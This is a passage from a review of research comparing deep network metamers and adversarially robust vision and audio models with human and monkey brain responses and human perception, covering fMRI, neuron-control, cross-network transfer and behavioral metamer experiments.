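A more stable model may even be worse at predicting brain responses to natural images. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models* reports that adversarial training made these predictions less accurate, so a comparison based only on accuracy would rank adversarially trained models lower.

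*Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* (Tuckute, Feather and colleagues, 2023) found that some audio networks did not predict auditory cortex responses to natural sounds well. Natural sounds can therefore identify a poor model, but they are much less useful for choosing between two good ones.

### Sounds that make two models disagree

In *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025) designed sounds to distinguish two such models. One was a standard network trained to recognize words in background noise. The other was a version trained against cochleagram perturbations with an L2 limit of 1, a kind of training that had made metamers more recognizable.

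They first fitted both networks to fMRI responses from 30 people in two earlier studies. The networks predicted responses to held-out natural sounds about equally well, and their predictions were almost the same. These predictions correlated about as closely as those of two copies of one network fitted to different sounds, so recordings of responses to natural sounds like these could hardly show which network was better.

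The researchers then synthesized a set of sounds that would make the predictions differ. Let s and r be the standard and robust networks' predicted responses of one voxel to all the sounds in the set. The search minimized the sum over all voxels of

cov(s, r)² + ½(var(s) − V)² + ½(var(r) − V)²

The covariance, cov(s, r), is zero when the two sets of predictions have no linear relationship. Sounds that all produce the same predicted response would meet this condition but would be useless in a scanner. The other two terms rule out such sounds by pushing the variance of each network's predictions toward a high target V, five times the variance for natural sounds.

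The synthetic sounds included speech-like sounds, gliding tones and dense clouds of noise. To check whether these sounds would also make the two networks' predictions diverge for new listeners, the researchers fitted both networks to fMRI data from another 20 people. The networks' predictions were less correlated for the synthetic sounds than for natural ones in nearly every voxel of each person, and in every voxel of the group average.

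Finally, they scanned six new people and fitted both networks to their responses to natural sounds, then tested the predictions on other natural sounds and on the synthetic ones. The two networks were again almost equally accurate for natural sounds. For the synthetic sounds, the standard network's accuracy fell to nearly zero throughout auditory cortex. The robust network's accuracy was slightly higher for synthetic sounds than for natural ones, probably because the synthetic sounds produced more varied responses.

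If one network predicts the responses well, the design guarantees that the other will do worse. When two sets of predictions are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with the actual responses cannot add up to more than 1. If one network reaches a correlation of 0.8, the other can reach at most 0.6, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The design does not determine which network will do better, and both could have failed, but the robust network did better almost everywhere.

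The search may also put a standard network at a disadvantage. Faint changes to a sound can greatly alter that network's activations, so the search can raise the variance of its predictions with changes that the brain hardly registers. That would explain why the score collapsed, and the test would still be fair, because the network predicted large differences in brain responses that did not occur. However, a score near zero on these sounds is weak evidence of how well the network predicts responses to ordinary speech.

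*Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2026) gives a later account of the method. The robust network predicted brain responses to the synthetic sounds better in every region tested, but the difference did not show at all with natural sounds. Responses to both sets of sounds varied along the same few main dimensions, and the robust network reproduced this pattern.

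### Controlling neurons in monkeys

Prince and colleagues found a similar result in vision. They recorded from face-selective parts of IT in two macaques and fitted a standard and a robust ResNet50 to responses to 800 photographs. At many recording sites, the two networks predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well.

The researchers then used each network to control the neurons. They changed each of ten photographs in 11 steps that the network predicted would gradually raise or lower a site's response. The next day, they showed the monkey the images and calculated the correlation between the intended and actual responses at the five most reliable sites.

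| Network used to make the images | First monkey | Second monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet50 | 0.470 | 0.308 |
| Robust ResNet50 | 0.855 | 0.711 |

Here each network made its own images, so the result does not depend on a search for images on which the networks disagree. The researchers also tested images for which one network predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses.

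These experiments used few sites and one pair of networks. According to *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025), an adversarially trained vision transformer also gave good control of neurons, so the advantage does not seem specific to ResNet50.

### Whether unnatural stimuli are a fair test

The monkey and fMRI results suggest that brain scores based on natural stimuli are too lenient. In both cases, networks with equal scores differed greatly, and the better network was the kind that has more recognizable metamers. This evidence comes from brain responses, so it does not depend on recognition being the right thing to measure.

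Some arguments still count against judging a model of the brain by whether people recognize strange images. Reznik and colleagues argue that unrecognizable images are a less direct test of where a model draws the boundaries between categories. Training teaches a classifier to tell bears from dogs, but not to tell either from an image with no object in it. Models can also match people closely on more ordinary stimuli, and Feather and colleagues cite examples from object recognition, speech, pitch and locating sounds. A researcher who only wants to predict brain responses to ordinary photographs may reasonably not care how the model responds to static.

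Natural stimuli have drawbacks even for that purpose. In a talk summarized in *Model-optimized stimuli* (Broderick and Feather, 2025), Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce reported that randomly chosen natural images often miss much of a neuron's response range, especially in higher visual areas. They also found that the assumptions built into advanced image generators can make neurons seem to respond to more complex features than they really do.

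Unnatural stimuli are a good test only if the brain responds to them consistently, and there is evidence that it can. *Deep sound synthesis matched to brain activity* (2026) describes sounds synthesized from patterns of activity in auditory cortex. These sounds were acoustically unlike natural speech and music but produced similar category responses, both in the cortex and in listeners' behavior.

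The objection about classifiers also applies less to a model of the brain, because the model makes predictions about brain responses regardless of what the classifier learned to distinguish. A metamer has nearly the same activations as its reference at the matched stage, so any linear map fitted from that stage to brain responses predicts nearly the same response to both. If a late-stage metamer of a bear looks like static, the model still predicts that IT will respond to the static much as it does to the bear.

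Researchers could test it by recording from IT while showing the original image and its metamer. If the responses matched, recognition would be the wrong test for a model of that area. A match seems unlikely, because IT responses carry a lot of information about which object is in view, and people usually see no object in the metamer.

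## Invariances private to one network, and whether people have them

When people fail to recognize a late-stage metamer, the network is invariant to a difference that affects human recognition. Other networks may share this invariance, in which case artificial networks have something in common that people lack. If they don't, the invariance is idiosyncratic, meaning that only that one network has it.

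### Showing one network's metamers to another

Researchers can test whether a network's invariances are private to it without any participants. They generate metamers from one network, give them to another and count how often the second network puts them in the same class as the reference image or sound. In 2019, Feather and colleagues found that even a network with the same architecture, trained from different starting weights, often failed to recognize metamers generated from the first network's late stages. Random differences in starting weights were enough to give the two networks different invariances, even though both had learned the same task.

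In 2023, Feather and colleagues extended the test to 29 image networks and 17 sound networks. For each network, they gave its metamers from every stage to all the other networks of the same kind and averaged those networks' accuracy.

The other networks generally failed to recognize late-stage metamers from the standard ResNet50 or its self-supervised versions. They did significantly better with metamers from the adversarially trained versions (P < 0.0001), and also did better with those from the intermediate stages of LowpassAlexNet, which has reduced aliasing. Adversarial training also made sound networks' metamers more recognizable to other networks, whether the perturbations were applied to the waveform (P = 0.011) or to the cochleagram (P < 0.001). Other networks recognized metamers from the standard sound network better than those from the standard image network, perhaps because all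 the sound networks begin with the same cochleagram and so share its invariances.

These are largely the same changes that made metamers more recognizable to people. Feather and colleagues found a strong correlation between recognition by other networks and recognition by people, both across 219 stages of image networks and across 144 stages of sound networks.

If networks shared many invariances that people lack, they would recognize one another's metamers even when people saw only noise. The correlation suggests that this seldom happens, and that much of the gap between networks and people consists of invariances specific to individual networks.

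Early-stage metamers mostly look like their references, so almost any observer will recognize them, while neither people nor other networks recognize late-stage metamers from standard networks. Those two groups alone would produce a high correlation. Stronger evidence of agreement is that adversarial training and reduced aliasing made metamers more recognizable to both people and other networks at similar stages. But the scores are averages for each stage, so they do not show that people and networks recognize the same images.

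### Why adversarial training seems to remove invariances

Other networks recognized a network's metamers better when that network had been adversarially trained. Feather and colleagues conclude that adversarial training removes some idiosyncratic invariances. If it had only replaced them with new ones that were just as idiosyncratic, other networks would have recognized the metamers no better than before.

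A network does not need adversarial training to recognize a robust network's metamers. In the comparison by Tausani and colleagues, standard networks also recognized nearly all of a robust ResNet50's late-stage metamers. Only five of the 29 image networks had adversarial training, so the robust networks were probably not recognizing only one another's metamers.

Removing an invariance from a network can help both people and other networks recognize its metamers, as a small example shows. Suppose three numbers describe an image: a is how much of a bear's shape it contains, and b and c are the strengths of two patterns unrelated to bears. People recognize the bear by a alone. Network A's score for the image is a + b, and network B's is a + c. The reference image is (1, 0, 0), so both networks give it a score of 1.

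A search for a metamer of network A starts from (0, 0, 0). Since a and b affect the score equally, the search raises them equally and ends at (0.5, 0.5, 0). Network A gives this image the required score of 1, but the image has only half the bear's shape, so network B gives it a score of 0.5. If training cuts network A's weight on b from 1 to 0.1, the search ends at about (0.99, 0.10, 0). This image has almost the whole shape, and network B gives it a score of 0.99.

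### Metamers that match several networks at once

In the same example, a search that must match both original networks ends at (0.67, 0.33, 0.33). With n networks, each sensitive to a different irrelevant pattern, the search ends with a = n/(n + 1), so four networks would give 0.8. The value of a rises with n because the bear's shape helps to match every network, while each irrelevant pattern helps to match only one.

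*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* tests this idea on real networks. The search reduces the same normalized mismatch that Feather and colleagues used, but it rotates through a set of networks, taking ten steps on each before moving to the next, for 40,000 steps in total. The researchers matched layers at 20, 50 and 80 percent of each network's depth. The table gives their description of the metamers from the deepest of these layers.

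| Set | Networks | Late-stage metamers |
|---|---|---|
| One convolutional network | VGG-19 | Unrecognizable |
| One transformer | ViT-B | Unrecognizable |
| Convolutional | AlexNet, ResNet18, ResNet50, ConvNeXt-B | Recognizable, with some noise |
| Robust convolutional | AlexNet, ResNet18, ConvNeXt-B | Recognizable and clear, with a faint checkerboard pattern |
| Transformers | DeiT-S, ViT-B, Swin-B, XCiT-S | Neither natural-looking nor recognizable |
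| Robust transformers | The same four designs | Natural-looking, but other networks often failed to recognize them |

About 25 networks outside each set classified the metamers. On average, they recognized 42 percent of those from late stages, compared with less than 20 percent in most of the researchers' earlier experiments.

No people took part, so where the paper describes images as recognizable to humans or human-like, it relies on the researchers' own impressions, automatic measures of image quality and how other networks classified the images. Feather and colleagues also suggest using other networks to screen new models for unrecognizable metamers, which would be much cheaper than recruiting participants. This is a reasonable first check, but networks can be poor substitutes for people. The judge networks recognized only 48 percent of the early-stage metamers, compared with 55 percent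 of those from the middle layers, although early-stage metamers usually look like their references. The researchers note that small changes can make networks misclassify images that people still identify easily.

The result for robust transformers is therefore hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that transformers, which combine information from the whole image at every layer, preserve natural textures but miss finer details that other networks rely on. But people may also recognize these metamers easily, in which case the problem may lie with the judges.

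A further experiment makes the contrast between architectures less clear. The researchers drew 100 random sets of two to ten networks, mixing architectures and kinds of training, and made metamers by matching the middle layers of the networks in each set. Other networks recognized 75 percent of these metamers on average. Recognition was 12 percentage points higher for sets that included a robust Swin-B than for those without it, and a robust ViT-B was associated with a gain of 9 points. These were the two largest gains, and both networks are transformers. Swin-B was in only 26 of the sets and ViT-B in only 19, so the exact figures are uncertain.

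A recognizable ensemble metamer also doesn't rule out unrecognizable ones in the set. In the example with three numbers, the search from noise doesn't end at the image (−1, 2, 2), but that image matches both networks exactly, and its shape is the opposite of a bear's.

### How alike robust networks are

If adversarial training removes invariances private to one network, robust networks should resemble one another more than standard ones do. Jones and colleagues proposed in 2022 that robust networks trained for the same task learn much the same representations, whatever their architecture or starting weights. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) found that this is only partly true.

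Each comparison used two networks with the same level of robustness, trained with L2 limits from 0 (standard training) to 3. Both networks classified ordinary photographs and metamers generated from the second-to-last layer of one of them. The search for each metamer started from a photograph of a different class, so a network that did not share the other's invariances would probably still respond to that starting photograph.

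On the metamers, more robust networks agreed with each other more often, which supports the conclusion that they have fewer idiosyncratic invariances. But on ordinary photographs, they agreed less often. This could be because robust networks make more mistakes, and two networks can be wrong in different ways, but Klabunde and colleagues found a more specific cause in the last layer, which turns the network's features into a decision.

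Among networks trained on the full ImageNet set, features became more alike as robustness increased, according to four measures. By three of the four, the features were more alike for photographs that the networks classified differently than for those they agreed on. The researchers then took networks trained with the limit of 3, removed the last layer and trained a new one on the existing features. The new classifiers were less accurate than the originals, but they agreed with one another more often, except in some pairs that included a ResNet18.

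Similar features therefore do not guarantee similar decisions, which may help explain how Reznik and colleagues found images on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed. The similarity of features also depends on the data. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 or a 100-class version of ImageNet, three of the four measures showed no reliable increase in similarity with robustness when the researchers used ordinary photographs. The increase appeared in all the datasets when they used metamers.

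Architecture also affects which invariances networks share. Ono and colleagues tested this with their models of human brain responses, built from 15 families of classifiers. They generated each metamer to match all the models in one family, then measured how much it changed the predictions of models in the other families. On their scale, 0 means identical predictions and 1 is the average squared difference between the predictions for two unrelated photographs. The average error was 0.087 within the matched family and 0.413 in other families.

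Metamers can also transfer between networks in only one direction. Metamers made for VGG networks preserved the predictions of other families fairly well, but other families' metamers did not preserve VGG's predictions. MobileNet showed the reverse pattern. This can happen when one network retains more information than another. Any metamer of a network that outputs both a and b is also a metamer of a network that outputs only a, but a metamer of the simpler network can have any value of b. Ono and colleagues warn that their search may also have contributed to the asymmetry, because the families have between 1 and 15 members and an image must meet more conditions to be a metamer for a larger family.

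They fitted these models to brain scans of eight people, and the pattern of transfer between families was similar whichever person's scans they used. When they tested the same metamers on models fitted to someone else, the new pattern had an average correlation of 0.872 with the original. This does not show that the eight people have the same invariances, because all the models use the same pretrained networks, and any information a network discards is missing from all eight people's models.

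### Whether people have idiosyncratic invariances too

Feather and colleagues raise the possibility that each person, like each network, has some invariances that others don't share. If researchers could generate metamers from one person's visual system, other people might see only noise in them. Unrecognizable metamers would then be a normal result of comparing any two recognition systems, rather than a problem specific to artificial networks. Researchers cannot test this directly, because nobody can generate metamers from a human brain as they can from a network.

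People's color vision does differ in this way. Someone who lacks one class of cone accepts color matches that most people reject. It is much less clear whether anything similar happens at later stages of processing, where people recognize a bear or a word.

Feather and colleagues reply that several changes to training and architecture greatly reduced the idiosyncratic invariances of their networks, so a recognition system can have fewer of them. They tested only a few such changes and expect others to help further.

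The reply shows that these invariances can be reduced, but not that the human brain has reduced them. None of the networks in the reply was completely free of them. If different starting weights can give two copies of a network different invariances, different genes and experiences could plausibly do the same to two people.

Even if people have idiosyncratic invariances, a network that classifies an image of static as a bear when no participant does is wrong about how every one of them recognizes images. The objection matters more for deciding how closely a network needs to match people. A network should not have to match people better than they match one another, but nobody knows how often one person would recognize another's metamers.

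### Searching for human metamers through behavior

Researchers can still look for human metamers by gradually changing an image and asking people what they notice. Kamao and colleagues developed MAME (multidimensional adaptive metamer exploration) to do this. The search starts from a photograph instead of noise and changes it until the viewer can see the difference.

The researchers derived the directions of change from a robust ResNet50. They gave it 1,000 photographs and measured how strongly each pair of filters responded together, summed over all positions. These measurements describe an image's texture but not its layout. At each of three stages, the researchers used independent component analysis to select three patterns of variation. Each pattern can become stronger or weaker, giving 18 directions in total.

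On each trial, a viewer sees the original and an altered version in random order, away from the center of gaze, for 200 milliseconds each. Then a third image appears, identical to one of the first two, and the viewer says which one it matches. After two correct answers in a row, the program makes the next change smaller, and after a mistake it makes the change larger. The size of the change settles where viewers are right about 70.7 percent of the time, because the probability of two correct answers in a row is then 0.707², or one half. Eight people completed 1,350 trials each over two days, while a computer generated the images during the sessions.

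The eight people had fairly similar thresholds, with a standard deviation between people of 10 to 20 percent of the average for a given stage and distance from the center of gaze. But this is weak evidence against invariances private to one person. Each person's threshold is an average over six directions, which could hide an unusual insensitivity to one of them. The search also stops near the photograph, at the first change the viewer can reliably see, so it would never find a distant metamer that looked like static to everyone else.

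People were least sensitive to changes based on the network's first layer. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network matches human vision less well in early processing than in later processing. Early stages did best in the recognition experiments, but both results could easily be true of the same network because the two methods detect opposite errors. Every step in MAME changes the network's activations, so if people don't notice a step, they have an invariance that the network lacks. The metamer test detects invariances that the network has and people lack.

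*Generating metamers of human scene understanding* describes an experiment on what people take in from a whole scene. Forty-five participants each viewed 300 scenes while a camera tracked their gaze. Each scene disappeared after the participant had looked at one to ten places in it. MetamerGen then generated a new version within five seconds, using detailed features from those places and blurred features from the rest. The participant saw either the original or the new version for 200 milliseconds and judged whether it was the same scene as before.

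Participants answered "same" for 29.4 percent of the scenes generated from their own gaze. Twelve other people saw scenes generated from randomly chosen places and answered "same" 27.7 percent of the time, which is not a significant difference (P = 0.24).

A follow-up experiment with ten people shows that these rates should not be taken too literally. They answered "same" for 54.5 percent of scenes generated by the same method, perhaps partly because some of the other scenes in their experiment were much worse. The rate was 45.8 percent when MetamerGen used only the blurred features and 8.4 percent when it used only the details from places the viewer had looked at, so the general layout of a scene evidently mattered more than the details. Because of the five-second gap, a "same" answer may also mean that the viewer saw a difference and then forgot it.

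A human version of the transfer test would take images that one person cannot tell from the original and show them to other people. MAME makes this feasible, at least for images close to the original photograph, because it finds a separate boundary for each participant.

### Possible causes

Networks may acquire idiosyncratic invariances because their training data don't fully determine what they learn. If two features, x and y, are equal in every training photograph, then the scores x, y and 3x − 2y are identical throughout training, but they differ for a synthetic image in which x and y are unequal. A network could learn any of these scores, depending on its starting weights. This fits the finding that two networks with the same architecture can fail to recognize each other's metamers.

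This explanation is less useful for understanding why some kinds of training work better than others. More photographs should rule out some of the possible functions, yet late-stage metamers from networks trained on much larger datasets were still almost unrecognizable. The extra images were also photographs, so they may have done little to determine how a network responds to static. Adversarial training does add unnatural images, but only ones very close to photographs, and it is not obvious why training on them should lead a network to a function closer to human perception.

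Feather and colleagues suggested another possible explanation, which would apply to both HMAX and the deep networks. The brain may "untangle" an object's identity from its pose instead of discarding the pose. If a stage had one activation for how bear-like an object is and another for the direction it faces, a metamer at that stage would have to match the original in both respects.

However, Jacobsen and colleagues showed with their invertible network that keeping information is not enough. Identification also has to use the right information. Training on several tasks might encourage this, since reporting both what an object is and how it is positioned requires a more accurate representation of its shape.

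Feather and colleagues consider generative models especially promising. The networks in their experiments are discriminative, so they estimate how probable each class is for a given image, whereas a generative model estimates how probable an image is for a given class. Suppose a patch of static has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ among pictures of bears and 10⁻²³ among pictures of dogs. If these are the only two classes and they are equally common, a discriminative model can correctly assign "bear" a probability of 99.9 percent, because the static is a thousand times more probable among pictures of bears. A generative model also represents how improbable the static is among pictures of either animal. If its activations include those probabilities, a metamer of a bear photograph has to be about as probable among pictures of bears as the photograph itself, which should exclude most static.

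Earlier work on small-scale tasks suggested that adding a generative goal to training brings a network's representations closer to those of people. But in 2023, Feather and colleagues knew of no way to build generative models that could recognize objects or speech as well as people do, so they could not test one.
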